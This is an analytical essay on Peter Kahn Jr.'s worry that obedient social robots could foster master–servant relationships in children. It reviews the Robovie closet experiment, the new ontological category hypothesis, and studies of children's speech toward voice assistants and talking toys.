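# Peter H. Kahn Jr.'s worry that social robots could foster master–servant relationships

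## What Kahn argued, and where he said it

Peter H. Kahn Jr. is a developmental psychologist at the University of Washington who studies how people relate to nature and technology. In the 2000s and early 2010s, he and his colleagues ran a series of studies of children with robots. They also raised a worry about personified robots, which are built to speak and act as if they had a personality, feelings and wishes. A child may well treat such a robot as a friend, but the child's family owns it, and it does what the child tells it. Kahn and his colleagues asked whether this is a master–servant relationship, one that could make domination seem normal and deprive the child of the give-and-take through which, in their theory, children develop morally. They mostly posed this as questions for parents and designers, and their best-known experiment, with a humanoid robot named Robovie, did not test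 it.

The University of Washington lists Kahn as a professor of both psychology and environmental and forest sciences, and his view of adaptation connects his work on nature and robots. In his faculty profile, Kahn grants that people will adapt to the loss of nature and to new technology, but adds that adapting is not always good for a species. His example is an African elephant, which can adapt to a zoo enclosure the size of a parking lot without flourishing there. His worry about robots is similar. He expects children to take to robots easily, and he is concerned about what they would be adapting to.

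### The theory: moral growth through conflict with peers

Kahn starts from the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who in 1932 distinguished two kinds of social relationship. *What is a human?* (Kahn, Ishiguro and colleagues, 2007) summarizes the distinction as one between heteronomous relationships, which rest on one-sided respect for authority, rules and the social order, and autonomous relationships, which rest on equality and mutual respect. Piaget thought children begin to form autonomous relationships in middle childhood, largely through dealing with other children.

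Other children matter here because, unlike a parent, they cannot end a quarrel by decree. Two children who want different things must either find something both will accept or stop playing. Piaget called the unsettling effect of such clashes disequilibration. The child's present way of thinking cannot cope with the other child's wishes, so the child has to build a better one. In Kahn and colleagues' account, a more adequate solution is one that addresses a larger set of competing interests.

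The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg developed a similar idea into a sequence of six stages. In the first two, people reason from fear of punishment and from self-interest. In the next two, they reason from what others expect and what the social system requires. Moral thinking becomes autonomous only in the last two, which people reach in adolescence, if at all.

Elliot Turiel, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the closest of the three to Kahn. Kahn received his doctorate from Berkeley in 1988, according to a biography from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), and he and Turiel published a paper on children's conceptions of trust that year. Turiel's domain theory holds that children distinguish moral rules from conventions. For example, children typically change their answer about whether pupils may call teachers by their first names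 if the principal allows it, but not their answer about whether an older child may start a fight with a younger one.

Kahn and colleagues cite all three men for the claim that friction between peers drives moral development, though the three agree on little else. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) say that the studies done under domain theory count against Kohlberg's picture of one overall structure of moral thought. They also concede that domain theory has struggled for decades to explain how moral reasoning changes with age, which is a problem because the worry about robots is a claim about such change. The modest idea the three share is that children learn to weigh other people's interests when those interests conflict with their own. This seems plausible enough, but it doesn't establish how much friction a child needs, and therefore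 how much time with an obedient robot would be too much.

Kahn applies Piaget's idea of heteronomous relationships to a case where the child's role is reversed. In the relationships that interested Piaget, the child defers, usually to an adult, but with an obedient robot the child is the authority. Kahn's extension is reasonable, since a child who only gives orders has as little to negotiate as one who only obeys them. However, evidence about children under strict adults would not automatically apply to children in charge of compliant machines.

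### From robot dogs to robot servants

Kahn's worry began with AIBO, a robot dog that Sony sold for about $1,000. In 2002 he and Batya Friedman, an information scientist who was also at the University of Washington, were observing 80 preschoolers, aged three to five, who each spent 40 minutes with AIBO. The children stroked it and tried to train it, much as they would a live animal. "It's not a real, reciprocal relationship," Kahn told the university's news office. He pointed out that nobody has to feed AIBO and that it doesn't care about anybody, even if it seems to.

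The news office went further in background notes to the same story. It wrote that because an owner can put a robot dog in a closet and leave for a weekend's skiing, living with one for a long time "may diminish people's moral relationships with animals" and even with other people. The office gave no argument for extending the claim from animals to people, but the sentence is a press officer's summary of a research program, so it would be unfair to hold Kahn to its wording. The underlying concern also appears in the research papers. Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003) read what AIBO owners wrote in online forums and found that 59% spoke of the dog in terms of social rapport, while few granted it moral standing, meaning that a person could wrong it. They feared that people, especially children, would accept robotic pets without the moral responsibilities that come with live ones. A year later,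 in *Social and moral relationships with robotic others* (2004), Kahn and four colleagues called the human–robot relationship "psychologically impoverished", above all from a moral point of view.

The concern about AIBO in these early texts is that it needs nothing from its owner. Kahn and colleagues introduced the idea of servitude in the 2007 paper, which proposed nine psychological benchmarks for judging how humanlike a robot's dealings with people are. In explaining why one of these benchmarks, reciprocity, matters, they briefly remark that children would find it difficult to develop morally if their primary relationships were with slaves who served them, because little in such a relationship would require the children to readjust their interests and desires. They cite no study of children who grew up that way. They deduce the claim from Piaget's theory, so it is only as well supported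 as that theory.

They then imagine the opposite case. Sam, aged seven, is playing cards with a humanoid robot called Jessie. Sam wants to play only five card draw, but Jessie prefers seven card draw and suggests taking turns. Sam refuses and says he just wants Jessie to do what he wants. Jessie tells him that he can go home, then. Sam proposes go fish, which they both like. The compromise is Sam's own idea, but he reaches it only because Jessie was prepared to stop playing. If Jessie had obeyed him, he would not have needed to find one.

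Kahn and colleagues leave open whether people can engage "substantively" in reciprocal relationships with humanoids. The word "substantively" matters because children already met a weaker standard with a robot dog. In the AIBO study, the researchers counted 683 attempts at reciprocity with the robot dog and 180 with a stuffed dog. But they defined reciprocity there as behavior that expects a response in kind, and they included verbal directives, such as when a boy puts a ball in front of AIBO and says "Kick it!" A child could have hundreds of such exchanges without once having to give way. Kahn and colleagues raise this danger in the 2007 paper, writing that relations with humanoids might take on a "strange hybrid unidirectional form", in which the human can control or at least ignore the robot "with social and moral impunity".

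In the same paper, Kahn and colleagues criticize the vocabulary of computing. Engineers speak of people "using" a system, which suits a satellite navigation device well enough. But Kahn and colleagues observe that the word has ugly connotations when one person uses another, and one of their examples is a plantation owner using slaves. They argue that humanlike robots will affect people socially and morally in ways that the word "using" leaves out, though they do not conclude that using a robot wrongs it.

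Kahn and colleagues stated this worry most fully in 2012, in the closing discussion of the Robovie paper. They ask the reader to imagine that a humanoid robot looks after their eight-year-old son every day after school. The boy considers it a friend, perhaps one of his best friends. He tells it to bring him a glass of water, then to play cards with him, then to play the game he wants. They ask whether a parent would want the robot to do everything he says, whether building it that way would set up a master–servant relationship "that you would like not to reify", and whether it would do away with the "essential tug and tussle of peer interaction" on which moral development depends. They note that no child accepts all of another child's commands.

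To reify an idea or a social arrangement is to turn it into a thing, or to treat it as one. The paper does not define the word. It probably means that a machine built for total obedience would give concrete, everyday form to the idea that some parties command and others serve, and that a child who lived with the machine would come to take that arrangement for granted.

Kahn, Heather Gary and Solace Shen returned to the point in *Children's Social Relationships With Current and Near-Future Robots*, a 2013 article in *Child Development Perspectives*. They wrote that children might dominate robots and reify a master–servant relationship. Their editorial *Social and Moral Relationships with Robots* (2013) still showed a debt to Piaget. Its subtitle includes the phrase "genetic epistemology", his name for the study of how knowledge develops.

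Kahn's complaint changed over about a decade. In 2002 it was that a robot dog could not make a child responsible for anything, and by 2012 it was that a robot companion could not make a child give way. Both are failures of reciprocity, but the later one is more serious because the child might also learn a bad lesson, rather than only missing a good one.

### The argument as a reconstruction

Kahn and colleagues never set the worry out as a formal argument. The numbered version below is a reconstruction from the texts above.

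1. Children will treat personified robots as social others, that is, as partners in a social relationship, for example as friends or confidants.
2. Families will own these same robots, and manufacturers will build them to obey.
3. An obedient companion gives a child no practice in reciprocity, the mutual adjustment between two parties who can each make claims on the other and refuse.
4. Habits that children form with robots carry over to how they treat people.

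Therefore, robots built to obey could make domination seem a normal way to relate to others.

Premise 1 distinguishes the robot from a dishwasher. A dishwasher also serves a child at the press of a button, but this causes no worry because the child does not regard it as a companion.

Premise 2 is partly a forecast about business. In the University of Washington psychology department's report on the Robovie study, Kahn said corporations "will go with the design that makes the most money", whether or not it is best for children. He did not say that obedient robots sell best, but the argument depends on something like that, because it would not apply if the robots on the market argued back.

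Premises 3 and 4 describe separate routes to harm. In the 2012 discussion, Kahn and colleagues list them together as things a designer would have to assume away before building robots that let people treat them as objects. Premise 3 describes displacement, in which time with the obedient robot replaces time with other children and the child loses practice. This harm depends on how much time with other children the robot replaces, so an hour of bossing a robot does no harm by this route if the child would otherwise have spent it alone with a puzzle. Kahn and colleagues seem to have recognized this, since the 2007 remark about slaves concerns a child's *primary* relationships, and the 2012 paper refers to robots substituting for people so much that they interfere with moral development.

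Carryover, the route through premise 4, can happen even if the robot takes no time away from other children. A child with plenty of friends might still pick up a way of behaving with the robot and try it on a younger sister. Evidence against one route therefore does not refute the other. The argument relies mostly on carryover to conclude that a child would come to think domination is normal, because displacement alone would only make the child bad at compromise.

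The master–servant worry depends on whether ordinary bossiness toward robots carries over to people, and the 2012 text leaves that question open. When Kahn and colleagues discuss carryover, they write about *mistreating* robots and cite research on violent television and video games. The eight-year-old in their example does nothing violent; he asks for water and picks the game. Shen (2015), in *Children’s Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, a doctoral dissertation that Kahn supervised, has the same emphasis on mistreatment. Shen quotes a 15-year-old who thought it acceptable to dehumanize a robot, since it isn't human, but who wondered what would stop someone trained in "this damaging thing" from doing it to their own child or pet. Shen left this question for future research.

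Neither route requires the robot to feel anything, because the people at risk are the child and whoever the child deals with later. The 2007 paper sets aside whether robots can really feel or share, and the 2012 paper grants that present robots lack moral standing and arguably can never have it.

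## Friend and property: the Robovie experiment and the new ontological category

The numbered argument starts from the claims that children will take personified robots as companions and that families will own these robots, which will obey them. The best evidence on how children see that combination comes from the Robovie experiment, which Kahn and colleagues published in 2012. They recruited 90 children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15. The sample was not broad, since the children came from a University of Washington participant pool and 73 of the 86 who gave their race were white.

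### Fifteen minutes with Robovie

Robovie, from the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute in Japan, is a humanoid robot on wheels with two arms and a moving head. It can run by itself, but in this study a person at a computer nearby secretly controlled it, a method called the Wizard of Oz technique. The technique gave every child nearly the same session and let Robovie do things it couldn't do on its own. It fooled most of the children. When the interviewer later mentioned another child who thought a person was controlling Robovie, 81% said that child was wrong.

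The visit began with a handshake and small talk. Robovie showed the child an aquarium, won a disagreement with the experimenter about where the coral came from, and asked the child to move a ball out of its path. The experimenter made an excuse to leave the two alone for a while, and Robovie complimented the child's shoes but got the color wrong. Then they played I Spy, and Robovie asked for a hug.

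During the second round, while Robovie was trying to guess the child's object, another experimenter came in and told it to go into the closet because "We aren't in need of you anymore." Robovie objected that this was unfair, since it hadn't had enough chances to guess. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and that the unfairness didn't matter to it. Robovie replied that it did matter and that the remark had hurt its feelings. As the experimenter led it away by the arm, Robovie said it was scared of being alone in the dark.

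Nearly all the children had shaken hands with Robovie (97%) and hugged it (94%), but it had asked them to. Their unprompted behavior is more informative. Some (38%) started an exchange of their own, such as asking Robovie what it liked to do, and 58% didn't correct the mistake about their shoes. Over a third of those who didn't correct it said afterwards that they had wanted to be polite or had found the moment awkward, and one didn't want to "embarrass him", a concern people don't have about ordinary machines.

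Yet hardly any of the children spoke up for Robovie. During the closet scene, only 3% made more than a minimal remark, while 58% looked over at the first experimenter. They may have thought nothing was wrong, or they may have deferred to the adults in the room, as children usually do.

### What the children said

In a 50-minute interview afterward, most children described Robovie as a social other: 77% said that it could be their friend, 84% that they might like to spend time with it if they were lonely, 57% that they could trust it with a secret, and 60% that it had feelings.

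For the moral questions, Kahn and colleagues wanted a stricter measure than the one in earlier studies of the robot dog AIBO. Those studies had asked, among other things, whether it was all right to throw AIBO in the garbage, and a child might say no because AIBO was expensive. In the Robovie study, a child's answer counted as moral reasoning only if the child said that putting Robovie in the closet was not all right, said it would also be wrong in a country where people did this all the time, and gave a reason that concerned fairness to Robovie or its well-being.

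On the first test alone, 54% of the children said it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98% for a person and none for a broom. Objections that met all three tests, and so counted as moral, came from 31% of the children for Robovie and 74% for a person. Since about a quarter of the children didn't meet all three tests even for a person, 31% is probably an underestimate of how many felt they owed Robovie something.

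Only 14% of participants said that a person could not own Robovie, and only 11% said that a person could not sell it. The rest included people who gave hesitant or conditional answers rather than a yes, which the researchers counted as failing to affirm the robot's standing. Still, if 77% thought Robovie could be a friend and only 14% ruled out owning it, at least 63% thought it could be a friend and did not rule out owning it.

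| Percentage of children who said that | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie can be their friend | 83 | 87 | 60 | 77 |
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| putting Robovie in the closet was not all right | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| a person cannot own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| a person cannot sell Robovie | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| aliens should not make Robovie their maid | 83 | 77 | 57 | 72 |
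| aliens should not sell Robovie | 70 | 73 | 47 | 63 |

Some of the children's reasons come close to Kahn's worry. *Coding Manual for the “Robovie, You Need to Go into the Closet Now!” Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2010) contains the interview questions with sample answers. One child said Robovie was "like your personal slave", because you could probably make it do whatever you wanted. The manual lists this remark among the reasons for permitting ownership. Another child said that a robot "needs to listen to whoever's giving him orders". The manual doesn't give the frequency of such reasons, so they show only that some children already thought of robots this way.

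### Aliens who want a maid

The last moral questions concerned a story that the interviewers introduced as pretend. Aliens come to an Earth with no humans, only Robovie. They put it in a warehouse for a few years, then make it their "personal maid and worker", then sell it to other aliens. In an alternative ending, they crush it for recycling. Kahn and colleagues left humans out of the story so that the answers would concern Robovie's own standing rather than anyone's interest in it. Most children objected to each act: 72% to the warehouse, 72% to making Robovie a maid, 63% to the sale and 79% to the crushing.

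Only 11% of the children said that a person could not sell Robovie, but 63% said it was wrong for the aliens to do so. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Interviewers asked "Can a person sell Robovie?", which a child could take as a question about what the law allows or what shops do. About the aliens, they asked whether the sale was "all right". A child could consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the second. It would support Kahn's worry if children saw what is wrong with robot servitude but made an exception for human masters, but these answers, drawn from a setting of I Spy partners and alien maids, are weak evidence that they do.

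The aliens also may not rightfully own Robovie. One child objected that they "don't really own him". Another thought the sale was fine because the aliens had found Robovie and nobody else was left to own it. Children who reason this way are judging the aliens' claim to the robot, and they might accept the same treatment from a rightful owner. Others objected to servitude itself. One called the arrangement slavery, and maintained this when the interviewer asked whether it applied even to a robot. The published percentages don't separate these groups, and nobody asked the children whether it would be all right for a *person* to make Robovie a maid, which would be the most useful comparison.

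### The skeptical fifteen-year-olds

The 15-year-olds granted Robovie less moral standing than the younger children did. On a scale that combined all 14 moral questions, they averaged 5.6, against 8.6 for the 9- and 12-year-olds together. The 15-year-olds were split, with 14 of the 30 belonging to a cluster of children who averaged only 2.3.

Kahn and colleagues stress that more than half of the 15-year-olds still saw Robovie as "a mental, social, and partly moral other". I think this is generous, because in their own cluster analysis only 12 of the 30 belonged to the groups that scored high on both the mental and the social questions. Another four scored high on the moral questions but not on those two. The evidence for friendship is stronger, since 60% of the 15-year-olds said Robovie could be their friend, though only 43% said it had feelings. Premise 1 is about companionship, so the decline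 with age weakens it less than it weakens any claim about robots' moral standing.

Shen later found a similar decline with age using a much simpler robot, a commercial toy that the study called Momo. The 120 participants were aged 8 to 9 or 14 to 15. Half met the physical robot and half saw a version of it on a screen, and each watched an adult hit it with a book. Under a similarly strict test, 41 of the 60 who met the physical robot gave moral reasons why hitting it was wrong. Shen's percentages imply that these were 28 of the 30 younger children and 13 of the 30 older ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 31% for Robovie, because hitting a robot differs from shutting it in a closet, but they suggest that children's concern did not depend on Robovie's humanlike conversation.

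Adults may grant robots even less moral standing. Shen reports that when Rachel Severson, a co-author of the Robovie paper, asked people about hitting a robot dinosaur named Pleo, 42% of 7-year-olds, 52% of 10-year-olds and 12% of adults objected on strict moral grounds. People may grow out of the idea, or these adults may have objected less because they grew up without such robots, in which case today's children may keep their view. Only studies that follow the same children for years can show which explanation is right.

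### Who gave the orders

No child in the Robovie study commanded the robot. If anything, Robovie directed the children. It told them where to stand and what to point at, and all of them pointed to the coral and moved the ball when it asked. It was the experimenter who ordered Robovie into the closet. The researchers didn't measure how the children treated anyone afterwards. The experiment therefore bears on premises 1 and 2, but it doesn't test whether bossing a robot deprives a child of practice or changes how the child treats people.

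Even for premise 1, Robovie was an odd choice, because Kahn's worry concerns obedient robots and the researchers scripted Robovie to protest when it was ordered into a closet. It told the children that its feelings were hurt, and an interviewer then asked them whether it had feelings. A researcher outside the project told Live Science, in *Robots Could Be Future Playmates for Kids*, that the study showed how "endowing a robot with emotions" can lead children to consider its moral standing. But without a comparison group who saw Robovie enter the closet without protesting, we can't tell how much the protest influenced the children's answers. It seems to have affected at least one child, who remarked that maids "usually take commands" whereas Robovie had struggled with the command. Children might befriend an obedient robot without feeling moral concern for it, which would be worse from Kahn's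 point of view.

Fifteen minutes is also a short time to get to know a robot. Shen cites two longer studies. In one, Robovie spent two months in a Japanese elementary school, and many children formed something like a friendship with it. In the other, toddlers spent five months with a small humanoid in their daycare center and gradually came to treat it more as they treated one another. In a third study, however, children playing a card game smiled, laughed and gestured more with a robot than alone, but less than with a friend.

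On premise 2, the children's answers show that most of them would not find it strange for a family to own such a robot, but not whether families will buy one. Shen notes that in June 2015 the first 1,000 units of Pepper, a humanoid designed to live with families, sold out in Japan within a minute, at about $1,600 each. Those sales suggest demand for home robots, but they don't show that buyers want obedient ones, and interviews with children can't show what manufacturers will build.

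### A new kind of thing?

Kahn and his colleagues thought the children's answers might be mixed because personified robots represent a new ontological category, a hypothesis set out in *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (Kahn, Reichert and colleagues, 2011). Ontological categories are the basic categories into which people sort whatever exists, such as animals and artifacts. The 2012 paper provides some evidence for the hypothesis. When interviewers asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% of the children said yes, 48% said no, and 38% would not commit to either. One called it "half living, half not". Kahn and colleagues compare this to asking whether an orange object is red or yellow. A person could reasonably answer "neither and both", because orange is a color in its own right.

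If children do think this way, it would help explain how a friend can also be property. A child who saw Robovie as a person would presumably object to owning it, while one who saw it as a broom would readily order it about but wouldn't be practicing command over a companion. The new category combines the two, so it would remove the discomfort that might otherwise stop a child from commanding a friend, which is why the hypothesis matters to the master–servant worry.

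A skeptic could reply that if robots are a category of their own, children may learn that the rules for robots differ from the rules for people, and keep the two apart. Millions of children already have dogs, which are companions their families own. Dogs have needs and often ignore commands, so the comparison doesn't refute the worry, but it suggests that the problem is obedience more than ownership. The interviewers asked children to rank a human, a dog, a computer and a broom by how much each was like Robovie as a thing to own, but the 2012 paper doesn't report the rankings.

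Kahn and Shen (2017) returned to the hypothesis in *NOC NOC, Who's There?*, and Weisman (2022), in *Extraordinary entities*, spells out its main prediction, which is that today's adults may keep treating robots as exceptions, but children who grow up with robots will develop a third category alongside animals and artifacts. Weisman, a psychologist, doubts that this would be as unprecedented as it sounds. In Weisman's view, the line between animate and inanimate was never sharp, so something that straddles it need not be a new kind of thing. Germs, plants and spirits have never fitted neatly on either side, and young children have trouble classifying plants, even though people have always lived among them.

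Weisman allows that people seem to treat robots as animate in some ways and inanimate in others, whereas a germ or a ghost may seem to be neither. But Weisman also reports that in most studies, older children and adults agree that robots are non-living machines. The 38% who wouldn't classify Robovie look unusual by comparison, and their answers may be partly due to the fact that a human operator was controlling the robot.

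Severson and Carlson (2010), in *Behaving as or behaving as if?*, set out what it would take to establish the hypothesis. Children's descriptions of robots would have to cut across the usual categories, as they clearly do. Robots might turn out to resemble people in function rather than structure, as when children call a robot intelligent in its own way. The descriptions would have to persist as children grow older, and the evidence on this is mixed. Children who grow up with more advanced robots would have to differ from earlier generations, which nobody could yet have shown. Children would also have to mean what they say about robots.

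Interest in the in-between character of robots has outlasted the original proposal. Rozendaal and Levillain (2026), in *Delineating the Hybridity of Robotic Artifacts*, look for ways designers could use this character. Their work lends the hypothesis little support, because a designer can work with a hybrid object without assuming that people's basic categories have changed.

### Are they only playing along?

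The psychologist Herbert Clark argued in a 2008 keynote address that people who talk to robots are playing along. People have a lot of practice doing this with characters, which Clark calls "dynamic depictions" of people. An audience can weep over King Lear without believing that the actor has lost a kingdom, and on this view a child can comfort Robovie in the same way.

Kahn and colleagues give three replies. First, the children kept to their views for about an hour, even when interviewers pressed them to explain themselves. Second, their behavior matched what they said. Third, Severson asked 7- and 10-year-olds directly about pretense, for example whether they had to pretend that Pleo could feel their touch. The children admitted to pretending about a stuffed dog, but those who attributed social and moral qualities to Pleo were not pretending.

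The first two replies are weak, because a game can easily last an hour and a child absorbed in one will speak and act consistently. The third is much better, though it concerns a toy dinosaur rather than a talking humanoid. Severson and Carlson give a reason to expect its result, which is that a robot comes with a personality, so a child has less to invent than with a stuffed animal.

Some of the teenagers in Shen's study knew that Momo's emotions came from its programming and still counted them as emotions. If the code makes robots feel sad, one 14-year-old said, "then they are still sad". This is neither make-believe nor confusion about what a robot is, since the speaker knows how the emotion is produced. Datteri (2024) makes the related point in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* that, on a plausible reading of the terms, it is unclear how anyone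 could attribute a mental state to a robot without some commitment to that state being real.

Kahn and colleagues concede that a subtler kind of pretense is harder to rule out. They imagine a minister who preaches God's love for years while privately doubting it. Someone might live with a robot in the same way, saying and doing everything a friend would without believing in the friendship. Kahn and colleagues doubt this will happen often but offer no evidence.

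The master–servant worry would partly hold even if Clark were right. A child who only pretends that a robot is a friend still gets no practice in giving way during the game. But it would be harder to believe that the child would then treat people the same way, since children also play at being kings and pirates, and few parents fear that they will act like that outside the game.

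## Does ordering robots about change how children treat people?

The Robovie researchers did not measure how the children treated people afterwards. The limited evidence for displacement and carryover comes from other research, mostly on smart speakers and toys rather than humanoid robots.

### What an obedient robot would take out of the card game

In their 2007 paper, Kahn and colleagues imagined a card game between Sam and the robot Jessie that shows what a child would lose through displacement. Sam looks for a game they both like only after Jessie asks him how they can solve the problem and then refuses to play on his terms.

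An obedient robot would accept Sam's first suggestion, and the two would play five card draw until he got bored. He would have no reason to wonder whether his partner preferred something else, so, in Piaget's terms, nothing would unsettle his way of thinking.

A robot that states a preference but gives in when ordered might be worse. Suppose Jessie said that it preferred seven card draw but dealt five card draw whenever Sam insisted. Sam would be practicing overriding another party's stated wishes without consequences, which is closer to domination than playing with a machine that expresses no wishes.

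The scene is a poor model of life with a family robot in one respect. Jessie thanks Sam for coming over and can send him home, so Sam is a guest who could lose his afternoon with her. The eight-year-old in the 2012 example is at home with a robot his parents own. If it refused to play, he could turn on the television or ask a parent to change its settings. Refusal leads to compromise only if the child has something to lose, and he has less to lose with a robot that can't leave than with a friend who can. The invented dialogue doesn't show whether a robot could set off the clash of perspectives that Piaget described, which is what Kahn and colleagues asked.

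### Do robots replace other children?

Children have always had obedient companions. A child decides everything a doll does, and few people think that dolls stunt moral growth. Pets are less obedient, but they can't argue about which game to play. Most children also have siblings or classmates who refuse them several times a day. Kahn could reply that a doll can't talk, so a child eventually goes looking for a friend, whereas a talking robot could hold the child's attention for hours.

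This is plausible, but the eight-year-old loses little practice with peers if the robot that minds him after school replaces television or an adult babysitter, and a lot if it replaces a club with other children. American Scientist's *Child-Robot Interaction* (2020) similarly notes that it isn't clear whether robots isolate children more than television or video games do. The article adds that critics of robot companions often overlook parents absorbed in their phones, but acknowledges that some children may come to prefer a robot to their peers.

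There are hints of such a preference in Scotland. For *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, Andries and Robertson (2023) surveyed 166 children aged 8 to 11 and interviewed 28 primary-school children in groups. On the questionnaire, 62% said they trusted their smart speaker less than a friend, 28% equally, and 9% more. One boy said that on a really bad day he talks to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, because "I don't want to talk to a human". Some older children thought this was pointless, since parents would do something about the problem and Alexa would only play adverts.

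Other findings suggest that machines can bring people together. Naggita (2022) notes that a smart speaker may replace parents' lullabies and stories, but also that more family members helped with the cleaning in homes that bought a robot vacuum cleaner. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) cite an experiment in which a social robot led children with autism to talk more with other people than a comparison activity did. In their review *Novel Playmates in the Intelligent Era*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2023) conclude that robots increase children's social initiative and empathy, but warn, much as Kahn did, that robots may harm social development because they can't offer appropriate criticism.

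These findings don't show how much of a child's time with other children a companion robot would replace. Displacement is a much greater worry for a child who has few playmates and a robot that is always available than for one who spends the day at school and the evening with a brother.

### The analogy with violent games

In 2012, Kahn and colleagues relied on an analogy with violent television and video games. Given the effects that researchers had documented for these, they wrote, it would be "a lot to hope for" that mistreating robots had no effect on how people treat each other. They cited Bartholow, Bushman and Sestir's *Chronic violent video game exposure and desensitization to violence* (2006), which found that people who played violent games showed a weaker brain response to violent pictures than people who played other games, and that a weaker response predicted more aggression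 in a later laboratory task. The researchers controlled for participants' general aggressiveness, but the participants had chosen their own games, so the study could not establish that the games caused the difference.

Later research suggests that any effect of violent video games on aggression is small, and psychologists still disagree about whether it matters. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people over time and found that playing violent games predicted slightly more physical aggression later, even after accounting for earlier aggression. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) pooled a similar set of studies and estimated a correlation of about 0.06, though better-designed studies found correlations closer to zero. The American Psychological Association concluded in 2020 that violent games have a small, reliable association with behavior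 such as yelling and pushing, but that there was too little evidence to link them to violence.

If robots work like games, we should expect carryover to be slight and hard to detect, but they may not. Shooting a soldier on a screen has no counterpart in ordinary family life, whereas a child who says "bring me a glass of water" to a robot could say the same words to a younger sister. This makes carryover from robots easier to imagine, but the evidence about games can't show that it happens.

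### Do children talk to people the way they talk to machines?

Parents have worried for years that voice assistants teach children to bark orders. *The Future of Child Development in the AI Era* (2024) describes the reports of children becoming more demanding as anecdotal. Hiniker and colleagues tested more directly whether children carry a way of speaking from a machine over to people. They introduced 22 children aged five to ten to an animated character on a tablet, controlled by a hidden researcher. The character told each child that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that saying "bungo" would speed it up. The researchers chose a nonsense word so that any child who used it with people must have picked it up from the experiment.

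All the children learned the word, most without a reminder. They then talked with a second character, with a parent, and with a researcher they didn't know, each of whom slowed down at some point without mentioning the word. Parents tried slowing down again at home.

| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second character | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| A parent, in the lab | 13 of 19 (68%) |
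| A parent, at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| An unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |

So the habit spread to people within minutes, and for about half of the children it lasted until they got home. This gives some support to premise 4, especially since "bungo" is in effect a command that lets the child interrupt someone and change how they behave.

However, the children did not treat their parents like the machine. They said the word matter-of-factly to the characters, but 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent in the lab were playful or affectionate, and several parents described it as an inside joke. Some children objected to a parent behaving like a machine, and one asked, "Why are you acting like part of the robots?" Most children waited politely when the researcher asked questions painfully slowly.

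Hiniker and colleagues take this as a sign that children adjust what they learn from machines to the person in front of them. That is reassuring, but the study left out equals and weaker parties, such as a classmate or a younger sister, who matter most to Kahn's worry about carryover. Children have good reasons to be polite to an unfamiliar adult and affectionate toward a parent, but they might still boss a younger sister about. Hiniker and colleagues cite research showing that speakers use more coercive requests with people of lower status.

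The sample was also small, and a single session with a made-up word can't show what years of giving orders would do. Hiniker told the University of Washington (2021) that conversations with a voice assistant might still subtly influence the language or tone children use with other people.

### Why children think they may order Alexa about

Children's own explanations matter because a child who thinks commands suit machines but not people has a reason not to carry the habit over to people. In the Scottish study, 70% of the children who answered the questionnaire said it was not acceptable to be rude to Alexa, 21% said it sometimes was, and 9% said it was. None reported on the questionnaire that they were impolite to it. In the interviews, though, some said they shouted "Shut up!" when it wouldn't stop a song or a timer, which suggests we shouldn't rely too heavily on the questionnaire answers.

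Children who defended being rude to Alexa usually argued that machines are different from people. One child said that Alexa doesn't really have feelings, "But humans do, so it's a different side." Other children expected Alexa to punish rudeness, perhaps by refusing to play their song. One girl said, "It's not nice to practise being not nice", which is close to Kahn's reasoning.

Andries and Robertson also summarize a German study in which Festerling and Siraj (2020) watched 27 children aged 6 to 10 use voice assistants. Some said "please" and "thank you", but more of them used unfriendly or aggressive language, such as "you stupid thing". The children thought assistants differ from people because assistants are made to answer every request, while a person has a moral right to stay silent or ignore someone. Children who think this way recognize a right that Kahn feared an obedient robot would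 teach them to forget.

This is the best evidence against carryover, but children may hold a principle and still act from habit. One girl in Scotland, explaining why Alexa is a friend, said, "She doesn't go, 'No, I don't want to', she just plays it." Obedience seems to be part of what makes Alexa a good friend to her. If she came to expect the same of human friends, that would be the carryover Kahn worries about, but nobody followed up to find out.

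### Insulted toys and beaten robots

Toys that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can hold open-ended conversations, which makes them closer than smart speakers to the companion Kahn imagined. According to *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), there is limited research on how children use these toys. One of the few studies is *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), by Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues. In October 2025 they held two sessions at the University of Washington in which eight children aged 6 to 11 played with three talking plush toys from the company Curio.

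The children at first treated the toys much like new acquaintances. They asked about birthdays and favorite colors, and they often said "please" or sought permission before asking a question. But the toys kept losing track of the conversation or talking over the children, and stopped only when they heard the phrase "go to sleep". A boy the researchers call Joon politely asked for a different song, then repeated "stop", then tried "go to sleep". A girl banged on a toy's head and ordered it to wake up. The University of Washington reported that the children also began calling the toys "ugly" and "evil" and joked about throwing them into the ocean.

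These insults are weak evidence for Kahn's worry, partly because the children became rude when the toys failed to do what they were told. The study therefore can't show what children would learn from a perfectly obedient toy, but it does suggest that they expect obedience and become harsher when they don't get it. Two boys who failed to interrupt their toy gave up and worked with what it offered, asking it for jokes, and the interaction briefly went well. This somewhat resembles Sam's compromise, although the toy was malfunctioning, whereas Jessie stood up for a preference.

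The children also played together, in groups of two or three, and often negotiated with one another over what to do with the toy, so they practiced dealing with peers while they bossed it about. But the researchers had arranged the groups, and a child alone in a bedroom would have nobody else to negotiate with.

Dangol and colleagues cite fieldwork by Nomura and colleagues, who saw children mistreat a humanoid robot physically as well as verbally in a public place. In interviews with 23 of the abusers, aged five to nine, most considered the robot humanlike and said they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed abusing it. About half believed it could perceive what they were doing. *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children* (Yamada, 2023) traces how such encounters develop from a child's first contact with a robot to kicking and punching.

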